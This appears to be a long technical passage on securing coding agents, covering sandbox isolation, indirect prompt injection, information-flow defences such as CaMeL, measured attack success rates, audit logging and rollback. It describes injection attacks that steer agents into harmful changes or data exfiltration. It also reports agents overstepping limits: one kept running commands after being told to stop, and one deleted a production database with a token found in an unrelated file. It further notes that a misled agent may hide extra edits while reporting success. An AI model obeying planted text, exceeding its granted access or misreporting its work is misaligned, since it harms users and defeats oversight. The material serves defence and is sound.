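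Some reasonable starting points are:

| Work | What might lie outside the sandbox | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|---|
| A repair with familiar packages on a personal laptop | One developer's files | A restricted process |
| A repair with a stranger's code on a laptop that holds production keys | The company's servers and customer data | A micro-VM or a remote machine |
| 10,000 repairs for one company | Other repositories and the cluster's controls | gVisor or a micro-VM for each repair |
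| Repairs for companies that do not trust each other | Another company's code and secrets | A micro-VM for each repair, or separate servers for the most sensitive work |

These are judgements, not results from comparative tests. They assume the operator keeps the host up to date, since a neglected hypervisor may be a weaker boundary than a well-maintained kernel. An agent that operates desktop apps raises different concerns and needs a separate session or machine even if its files are harmless.

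Stronger isolation can be worthwhile even when an attack is unlikely. If a micro-VM adds six seconds to a ten-minute repair, the repair takes about 1% longer. A small team is more likely to object to the extra work of maintaining images, kernels and hosts, so it may do better to rent a managed service than to run Firecracker itself.

### Why network access and credentials often matter more

Suppose one developer runs the date repair in a micro-VM but gives it access to the whole home directory, the company's cloud credentials and any network address. Another runs it in a restricted process with access to one folder, no credentials and no network connection while the test runs.

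A malicious package in the micro-VM can read the credentials and send them to its author without attacking the hypervisor. The same package in the restricted process would first have to find a flaw in the operating system, and even then it would have no obvious way to send data out. The second arrangement is safer against this package even though its sandbox is weaker.

Microsoft recommends assuming that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, then asking what its environment can reach and where the credentials are while it runs. Docker argues in *17,600 Actions* that the same authority is dangerous whether the agent finds a harmful route by itself or an outsider redirects it through a poisoned document or package. Docker sells container software, but its argument applies equally to competing products.

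Some of this access is on by default. A cloud machine may have its own identity, and any program running on the machine may be able to obtain that identity's credentials. A standard Kubernetes setup gives each pod a credential for the cluster's control service and lets pods connect to one another. The date repair needs neither, so the company should disable the credential and block the connections. Agent Sandbox templates are a convenient way to apply these settings to all 10,000 repairs.

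A sandbox with write access to a shared repository folder can change the original files, however strong its isolation. It is safer to run the repair on a disposable copy and have the harness extract the proposed change afterwards. The harness should also treat the result as untrusted, because if it automatically runs a script that the sandbox produced, that code will run outside the sandbox.

An operator can check most of this without testing any escape technique. A harmless script, run in place of the failing test, can list the folders and environment variables it can access, look for credentials, and try to connect to an internal server that the policy should block. If the script finds the developer's cloud keys, moving it to a micro-VM won't fix the problem.

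## Protecting an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads

A tight sandbox would keep the stranger's setup script away from anything valuable. But the agent still has to read the date code, including the stranger's comment beside it. If the comment influences the model, the agent can do harm with access it needs for the repair. For example, it could fix the date and also weaken the company's check on large refunds, then submit both changes with the token it holds for submitting proposals. The sandbox would not block this, because the policy allows each of those actions.

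Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which someone other than the user plants hostile instructions in a web page, email, document or source file that the agent later reads. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions.

The effect can spread beyond the agent that read the text. Zou and colleagues describe a pipeline in which one agent reviews proposed changes and another deploys them to servers. A hostile comment on a proposal misleads the reviewing agent, whose summary goes into long-term memory. The deploying agent later retrieves the summary, trusts it, and releases malicious code.

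### Hardy's confused deputy

The story of the compiler that overwrote a billing file comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which sets it at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory, and the user named it as the file for debugging output.

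The date repair has a counterpart for each part of the story.

| Hardy's story | The date repair |
|---|---|
| The compiler, which acts for others | The coding agent |
| Permission to write to the compiler's directory, granted for statistics | The repository token, granted for proposing a date fix |
| The file name that the user supplied | The stranger's comment |
| The operating system, which checks only the compiler's permission | The repository host, which checks only the token |
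| Lost billing records | A harmful change, submitted with a valid token |

In Hardy's story, the user who ran the compiler also supplied the harmful file name. With a coding agent, an honest developer starts the program, and the harmful instructions come from a stranger who never has to log in to anything.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes failed. The compiler could have refused the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and administrators might add more. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

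He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

Capabilities also help a coding agent, since a token for one repository can't be used to change another, but they solve less of the agent's problem than of the compiler's. The compiler's code already distinguished statistics from debugging output, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each. An agent's model works out what to do from the text it reads, so the comment can change the agent's goal as well as the target of an action. The agent may then use the right token on the right repository to do what the stranger wants.

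### What the companies concede

In its documentation for agents on Windows, Microsoft warns of cross-prompt injection, in which malicious content in documents or on-screen elements "can override agent instructions" and lead to stolen data or installed malware. One of the principles on the same page is that agents are open to attack like any other software, so it must be possible to contain their actions.

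Anthropic was similarly cautious about browser agents that used Claude Opus 4.5. Its improved safeguards had reduced the success rate of attacks to 1.4%, but it wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

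These companies sell agents, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. But their warnings put some of the responsibility on users, who cannot realistically inspect everything an agent reads.

### Training, filtering and restricting the flow

Developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, filter or mark those results before the model receives them, or design the surrounding software so that hostile text has little influence over the agent's actions.

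Training the model to ignore planted instructions is the most convenient defence for users because it needs no configuration and the agent keeps its full flexibility. The model can also use context, so it might recognise that a request to change refunds doesn't belong in a comment about dates. But training only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, and an attacker can keep trying new wording.

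Filters add a check outside the main model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, in which a separate model removes hostile instructions while keeping the text the task needs. Other methods use less computation and leave the text in place. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can more easily recognise its origin, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These methods also depend on a model responding correctly, so they cannot guarantee protection.

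In the date repair, a filter that deleted every comment would remove the stranger's text, but also any explanation of why the date code handles February as it does. Deleting only suspicious comments could miss one that read like ordinary programming advice.

Companies often combine several methods. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting, carefully written standing instructions and a detection product called Prompt Shields. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which belongs to the third group and labels data by origin to restrict where it may go.

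### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, is the best-known design of the third kind. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works.

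Suppose the developer asks an agent to read bug report 412, find the email address of the colleague responsible for invoicing dates, and send that person a summary. Outsiders can edit the report.

1. The planning model receives the developer's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the report. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
report = read_bug(412)
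address = ask_reader("Find the responsible colleague's email", report)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the fault", report)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan one line at a time. It fetches the report and tags it with its source and a list of who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the report to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
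4. The interpreter tags the address and the summary as untrusted too, because both came from the report.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. A sensible policy would refuse here, because an outsider could have supplied the recipient's address.

A planted instruction in the report cannot add a step, since the planning model never reads it. It could still make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the summary there. The tags are meant to catch this second attack. If the developer had typed the colleague's address in the request, the address would be trusted and the email could go out, though the summary might still be misleading.

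CaMeL records where each piece of an agent's data came from, so the interpreter can check whether it may be used for a particular purpose. Hardy wanted the same kind of check for the compiler's files.

This scheme suits the date repair less well, because the agent can't choose which file to edit until it has read the error message, and its main work is reading untrusted code and writing more code. A planner could still set the steps in advance: run the test, have the reading model write a patch, run the test again, and submit one proposal. The comment could not then add a step that runs a setup script. But the patch would come from a model that had read the comment, so a colleague would still have to review it.

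### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL provided much better security than spotlighting or sandwich prompting, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Later tests suggest that the loss depends heavily on the model and on whether the policies are switched on.

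Some of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool output it has never received, while an ordinary agent can read the output and then work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably. They then ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that an orchestrating agent divides among four specialist agents. With CaMeL in each agent but no policies, task success was 21.6 percentage points lower on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

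Policies can have greater drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
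| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

The task columns count runs without an attack, and the attack columns count only the runs that finished. With 16 different tasks, the margins of error are wide, but the fall after switching on the policies is still large. It probably isn't unique to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which has comparable rules, fell from 15 to 8 of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks.

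Policies also block legitimate work, because people often want an agent to act on untrusted information. Paying a bill means using an amount and an account number from a document somebody else wrote. A rule that payment details must come from the user blocks real bills as well as false ones.

In 97 of the same experiment's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task gave the planner no reason to include, so the plan alone would normally block it. The policies mattered mainly for the other 47. However, planning first can fail even in the easier cases. One task asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a general program to carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

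### What 2026 research has changed

Randori recovers some of the lost tasks through "endorsement". While writing the plan, before anything untrusted arrives, the planning model can mark a value as acceptable for a particular use. For example, it can allow a payment to use the account number from a file the user named. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this permission by replacing the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of information-flow defences generally, because knowing where a bill came from does not prove that it is genuine.

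Garby and colleagues also dispute how reliable CaMeL's tracking is. Suppose a plan sets a variable to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the variable tagged as public even though its value reveals something about the balance. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it count as trusted. The first flaw requires an odd plan, which a stranger would have trouble causing. The second seems more worrying because ordinary plans often build strings. Garby and colleagues have a rival system to promote, but they checked its core guarantees with a proof assistant, which CaMeL's developers have not done for CaMeL.

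Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite map of the states the program could pass through, then has a model checker search every path for a violation. The company could require that no repair submits a proposal before it runs the test:

$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{propose}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{test}]$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. CaMeL detects a forbidden action only when the plan reaches it, perhaps after many model calls. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as closing an incident ticket, which is awkward to express as a check on a single tool call. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans, and it can't check rules that depend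 on actual values until the plan runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL that matters more for a fleet of agents. They gave CaMeL to three cooperating agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction. The orchestrating agent's planner never read the instruction, but its plan inserted the summary into a request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

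The coding agent could make the same mistake with its search agent's report. The search agent reads the stranger's comment and includes part of it in the report. If the coding agent then pastes the report into instructions for another agent, that agent receives the stranger's text as a trusted request.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One contains instructions, and the interpreter keeps tool output out of it. The other contains data, which the receiving planner can pass to tools but cannot read. On an extended version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

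The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 followed the planted instructions 36.1% of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed them only 2.1% of the time, but it also completed just 27.8% of its legitimate tasks, so it probably often failed to carry out the attacker's request because it was too weak, rather than because it resisted.

### Success rates for current models

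Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might do worse against attacks tailored to it. Much of the detailed public evidence on such attacks comes from Anthropic, whose July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports four tests. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on.

| Test | Design | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not reported |
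| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each by an automated attacker | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a desktop | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each by an automated attacker | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Using a browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each with attacks by professional testers | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

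The security firm Gray Swan built the first test with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several model developers, and it allows some comparison between companies. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, whereas the other companies' public services may have had some.

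The coding result is the most relevant to the date repair. The added safeguards in that test are probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 might do better.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know their target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. These obstacles protect coding agents less, because a stranger who wants to hide instructions in a comment can install the same product, copy the public repository and practise in private.

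Comparable figures have been hard to find elsewhere. Early in 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gave benchmark scores but no separate rates for different kinds of product or for repeated attempts. Google claimed increased resistance in its Gemini 3 card but gave no absolute rates.

### From one exposure to a hundred

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$ each time an agent reads one, and the agents read $n$ of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

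$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 1% per exposure, 100 exposures give

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.634,$$

or about 63%. An exposure here means reading text that contains an attack, which most repairs would never do. But if only one in a hundred of the company's 10,000 repairs involved such text, there would be 100 exposures. At the 0.56% that Opus 5 recorded in coding, the chance of at least one success would be about 43%. With probes, at 0.18%, it would be about 16%.

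The independence assumption can be tested because several of these experiments report both the rate per attempt and the result of many attempts. The table also includes an older result for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
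| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |

The assumption fails in every row, most clearly in the last. About 15 of the 2,800 desktop attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen. Averaging those rates and compounding the average makes the thirteen resistant scenarios look vulnerable.

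The tests don't show that a fleet is safer than the formula suggests, because they repeat attempts against one scenario, while a fleet reads different text in many repositories. If 100 unrelated attackers each planted a comment in a different repository, each exposure would be an independent draw from the easy and hard cases, and the formula with the average rate would be about right.

If the malicious instructions are in a single comment in a widely used package, the attack will tend to work on many of the agents or on none, because they all use the same model and read nearly the same text. In the extreme case, 100 exposures at 1% give only a 1% chance of any success, but a success compromises all 100 repairs. The expected number of compromised repairs is still one, as it would be if the attacks were independent. However, the company might clean up one bad repair fairly easily, while 100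 at once could be a serious incident.

Attackers also learn which attacks work. If they reuse those and discard the rest, $p$ rises over time, and a rate measured last month may be too low. The 63% figure is therefore more useful as a warning against dismissing small percentages than as a forecast for any particular fleet.

### Whether better models can solve it

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios when the model ran with the probes and auto mode's classifier. Without those safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. The Decoder relied on the result with safeguards for a headline suggesting that Opus 5 might have solved injection for browser agents. Even that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

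The case for relying on a model's own resistance is still stronger than it was a year ago. In the browser test without safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. A resistant model needs no special plan or policy and doesn't reduce the agent's flexibility. It can also interpret a text's meaning, which is the only way to detect that a bill looks false. But more capable models aren't always more resistant. Claude Mythos 5, which was about as resistant as Opus 5 in coding, had a rate of 29.7% in the browser test.

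Garby and colleagues argue that judging text by its content is an arms race, with attackers finding a way around each new detector. On that view, a defence should depend on where text came from, because an attacker who rewords a comment still cannot easily make it come from the developer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

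Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. For a personal assistant that sorts newsletters, a rare failure may be tolerable, and a good model with probes may be enough. For an agent that can move money or change production code, one successful attack may do more harm than years of convenience can make up for, and the attacker chooses when to try. Even if its model is hard to fool, the measured rates don't justify giving such an agent broad permissions. System designs still need a resistant model, because they can't tell a sound patch from a harmful one if both come from the same file.

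### Checking a coding agent for injection

For the date repair, the harness can set the order of the main steps in advance and withhold the proposal token until the tests have finished. It should pass the search agent's findings to other agents as data, never as part of their instructions. A simple rule outside the model can require a second reviewer for any proposal that changes files unrelated to dates. This would catch the weakened refund check, but not a subtle flaw in the date code.

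The agent's closing message is poor evidence of what happened. A misled agent may complete the repair and report success without mentioning the extra change it made. Better signs that it was misled are edits that the request didn't require, searches for files not named in the error message, and tool calls that begin just after the agent reads an outsider's text.

An operator can also plant a test instruction in a disposable repository that tells the agent to create an empty file, which is harmless, and count how often the file appears. At the rates measured here, a few runs without a failure are weak evidence that the agent is safe. It takes about 600 such runs to be reasonably confident that the failure rate for that instruction is below 0.5%, and a differently worded instruction might still succeed.

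## Recording, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

If a planted instruction gets past the defences or the model makes a mistake, the operator has to find out what the agent did, stop it and repair the damage. This is harder than with an ordinary program because an agent's actions may involve several processes, outside services and other agents.

### What belongs in the record

A useful record links an effect on the system to the request that led to it. An entry for one step of the date repair could contain the following.

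| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting identity | `coding-agent-17`, on behalf of the developer |
| Request | Fix the failing date test |
| Material the model had received | The error message and the current date file, including its comments |
| Tool call | Change two lines of the date file |
| Rule that allowed it | Rule 3 of the repair policy, version 12 |
| Effect on the system | One file written, no new processes, no network connections |

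Sharma and Shah would also record which documents the system retrieved for the model. If software summarised the documents first, they would record both the original text and the summary. An investigator could then reconstruct the model's input, although running the model on it again might produce a different answer.

When agents start other agents, the record also needs an identifier for each delegation. Sharma and Shah point out that ordinary traces can list every call without showing which delegation led to it. If one search agent serves two repairs at once, the trace might not show which repair each file read was for.

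Hostile code that takes control of the harness could alter these entries, so the harness should not be their only source. A gateway or the host can write the important ones to storage that the agent cannot change. Vendors now compete to supply such records for whole companies. Microsoft (2026), for example, says that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, is evolving into an "observability platform".

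### Matching the model's text with the kernel's events

The harness's log might show only that the model asked to run the date test and that the test passed. The kernel's events for the same minute might show that the test also changed a settings file and connected to an unfamiliar address, but they would not include the model's request to run the test.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to monitor an agent from outside its own code and match its model traffic to its system activity. One set of probes copies the traffic between harness and model where the encryption library handles it as plain text. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight links an event to a model response if the process descends from the agent, if the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name or command in the response also appears in the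 system call. A second model then reviews the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

In a test, a hidden instruction in a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model identified the attack. This is a single demonstration, and the reviewing model can itself make mistakes or be misled by injected text.

Matching by descent and timing fails when the effect comes later. An agent can create a scheduled job that the operating system starts hours after the agent has finished. The new process doesn't descend from the agent, and it starts long after the model's response. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a label identifying the model request to whatever the agent touches. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs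 it. In the paper's two case studies, the labels linked the original requests to a delayed job and to an instruction one session had left for another.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for processes and files, which can show that an agent's file influenced a later program. It does not read the model's traffic, so it cannot recover the request.

| Tool | Added running time | Test |
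|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | 2.9% on average | Three coding tasks, three runs each |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5% to 8.0% | Three coding tasks, five runs each |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2% to 3.5% | Several workloads on two kinds of processor |

Even an 8% slowdown would add only 48 seconds to a ten-minute repair. Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe misses a link or creates a false one, and labels that spread too easily could eventually connect the agent to much of the machine. Cui and colleagues deliberately accept some false links in Agent-Warden, which marks a parent process as influenced when its child ends, even if no data passed between them.

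Strong isolation can also hide events from the host. A micro-VM has its own kernel, so the operator must either put probes inside it or accept a less detailed record. The copied model traffic is also a privacy problem because it may contain source code and passwords from the conversation.

### Stopping more than the process

Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it, so a stop button has to act on software outside the model. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Jer Crane, 2026) cites a December 2025 case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor told an agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

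Ending the harness's process does that, but it may leave a good deal behind.

| What may remain | Why it continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A background program the agent started | It has left the harness's process group | Ending the whole container or virtual machine |
| A copied repository token | The host accepts it until it expires | Revoking the token, or a very short lifetime |
| The search agent | It runs elsewhere with its own token | Stopping each agent listed as a descendant |
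| Queued steps and automatic restarts | The runtime still has the job | Cancelling the job and disabling its restart |
| A scheduled job | The operating system starts it later | Deleting the job, or the disposable machine |
| A request another service has accepted | The service no longer needs the agent | Cancelling it there, or correcting the result |

In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) explain why even the local processes can be hard to stop. Linux lets a program move itself out of its process group, so a command that ends the group can miss it. A supervisor that looks up the processes one by one may miss a program that starts between the search and the command to stop them. Control groups (cgroups) track a process's descendants reliably, but somebody has to set them up before the agent starts.

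According to Sharma and Shah's first paper, an orderly termination should cancel tool calls in progress, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final audit record. If a call cannot be cancelled, the system should record how to correct its effects.

For the date repair, a sensible order is to stop the runtime from starting replacements, then revoke the tokens and block the sandbox's network, and finally end the sandbox. If the operator ends the sandbox first, the runtime may treat this as a crash and start the repair again. The operator should keep a copy of the disk before deleting anything if an investigation is likely.

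*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep their state for long periods, warns that a restarted agent may repeat an external action or regain authority it had already used up. For example, if the coding agent stopped just after submitting its proposal, its saved state might still list submission as the next step. A unique identifier on the proposal would let the repository host reject a second submission. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

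An operator can test the stop procedure with a harmless repair that starts a background program, a second agent and a delayed step. If any of them is still active a minute after the stop, or the repair's access token still works, the procedure is incomplete.

### What undo can and cannot restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's accumulated context from its effects on the world. Removing the last part of the conversation restores the context, but it doesn't restore a deleted file. For effects on the world, an action $a$ is reversible if there is another action $a^{-1}$ such that

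$$a^{-1} \circ a = \text{identity},$$

meaning that doing both leaves everything as it was. Restoring an edited local file from a saved copy is the usual example.

A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable. A company can refund a mistaken payment, although the bank statement will show both transactions and the customer may have gone without the money for a week. An irreversible action has no adequate remedy. Sending a message that reveals a secret is irreversible, because the recipient may already have read it.

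Whether an action can be reversed or compensated for depends on its content and on whom it harms. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation can follow it. That is reasonable for a meeting announced at the wrong time, but not for a leaked password. Similarly, under *Can You Undo It?* (2026), restoring a local file is not evidence that a disclosure has been undone. An agent that emails the invoicing code to a stranger and then restores the repository has reversed only the part that the developer can easily check.

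Software therefore needs to know an action's class before the agent takes it. *Can You Undo It?* proposes declaring the class of each tool call. MCP already lets a connector label its tools as read-only or destructive, but the specification warns clients not to trust these labels unless they come from a trusted source. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions when the operator writes the policy, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that cannot be compensated for.

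### GoEX and the case for checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early and clear case for building undo into an agent's runtime. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Judging afterwards is only acceptable if the user can undo a bad result or the runtime has limited the possible damage. GoEX is designed to provide both.

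GoEX can make an action reversible by pairing it with an undo action. A developer can supply the pair, or a language model can write it. For file and database operations, GoEX tests the pair in a container to check whether it restores the original state. GoEX can also work without an undo action by keeping a database transaction open until the user accepts it, or by saving versions of files in Git. These methods give stronger guarantees, but an open transaction may delay other users, and Git doesn't track files outside its repository.

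An undo written by a model is much less dependable. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get the undo wrong once for a new web service, and GoEX then records the failure. A single failed undo is tolerable for a chat message but could ruin a customer database.

GoEX gives sending email as an example of an action without a dependable undo. For such actions it limits access instead, so the agent might be allowed to read email but not send it. The first version chose credentials by looking for a service's name in the user's request. This is crude, because a request that mentioned the bank only to rule it out would presumably match too.

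### Snapshots and branches

With snapshots, an operator doesn't have to work out how to reverse each command. The operator saves the state, lets the agent work, and restores the saved state if the result is bad. Taking a snapshot on a file system such as ZFS copies no file data, because the system keeps the old version of a block only when something changes it. *Planarian* (2026) combines such a snapshot with a checkpoint of the running processes, so restoring an agent also restores the programs it had open.

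Saving memory takes longer. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 839.8 milliseconds per checkpoint for CubeSandbox and 1,072 milliseconds for a self-hosted E2B sandbox. At the E2B rate, checkpointing before each of 50 tool calls would add about 54 seconds. A simpler method, which copied the files and then repeated the agent's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds for a single restore, almost all of it spent restarting the agent and repeating those actions. *DeltaBox* presents a competing system, so its developers had a reason to look for slow cases.

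Wang and Zheng's prototype saves only files and adds a way to choose between several attempts. Suppose the coding agent has three ideas for fixing the February date:

1. The system freezes the repository and creates three branches. Each branch stores only the files that its attempt changes and reads everything else from the original.
2. The agent edits and tests the three versions at the same time, without one attempt affecting another.
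3. The first successful branch commits, which copies its changes into the original. The other two become invalid, because they started from a version that is now out of date.
4. If all three fail, the agent aborts them and the original remains unchanged.

Wang and Zheng built the file-system part, BranchFS, and measured it on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory.

| Operation | Median result |
|---|---|
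| Create a branch from 100 to 10,000 files | 0.29 to 0.32 milliseconds |
| Commit 1 KB of changes | 0.32 milliseconds |
| Commit 1 MB of changes | 2.1 milliseconds |
| Abort 1 MB of changes | 0.89 milliseconds |
| Read a large file | 1,655 MB per second, against 8,800 without BranchFS |
| Read it in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unchanged files | 7,236 MB per second |

These delays are negligible next to a model response that takes several seconds. According to Wang and Zheng, BranchFS also captures changes from shell commands, which Claude Code's own per-file snapshots miss. The proposed `branch()` system call, which would also end every process in a losing branch, did not yet exist when they published their results.

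Committing the first attempt that passes is risky if the test is weak, because an attempt that special-cases 31 January might pass before a proper repair does. The library that accompanies BranchFS can instead run several attempts and commit the highest-scoring one, which is safer if the score depends on more than the failing test.

BranchFS does not reverse network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest holding external actions at a gateway until the branch commits, and discarding them if it aborts. This works for submitting a proposal at the end of the repair, but not for downloading a package, because the agent needs the reply before it can continue.

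### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, the company Crane founded, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's entry *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credentials problem.

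According to Crane, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed anyone using it to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

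Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to the customer's whole account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed, though the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. More importantly, both say that the service accepted the request and deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, but the API the agent used did not.

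Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups appear unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. PocketOS had no access to these and waited more than 30 hours without knowing whether recovery was possible. The restore came too late to spare its customers the emergency work they did in the meantime.

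Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make token permissions clearer. The delay is a good safeguard because it works whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request. Prisma's database tools block the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents, but only if the tools detect the agent. A delay can also fail if nobody notices the deletion in time or if the same token can skip the waiting period.

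Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, then published its reply and called it a confession. In it, the agent admitted to guessing and listed the rules it had broken. The reply may be accurate, but a model generated it after the deletion in response to an accusatory question, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The request in Railway's records is better evidence of what the agent did.

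### What the date repair can roll back

| Action | What undo can achieve | When a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the disposable copy of the repository | Discarding the branch restores every file | After the repair, by reviewing the change |
| Install packages and run tests | Deleting the sandbox removes files and processes, but cannot recall data a package has sent out | Before the agent adds a new package |
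| Send code to the model's provider | Nothing can guarantee that every copy is gone | Before the company adopts the agent |
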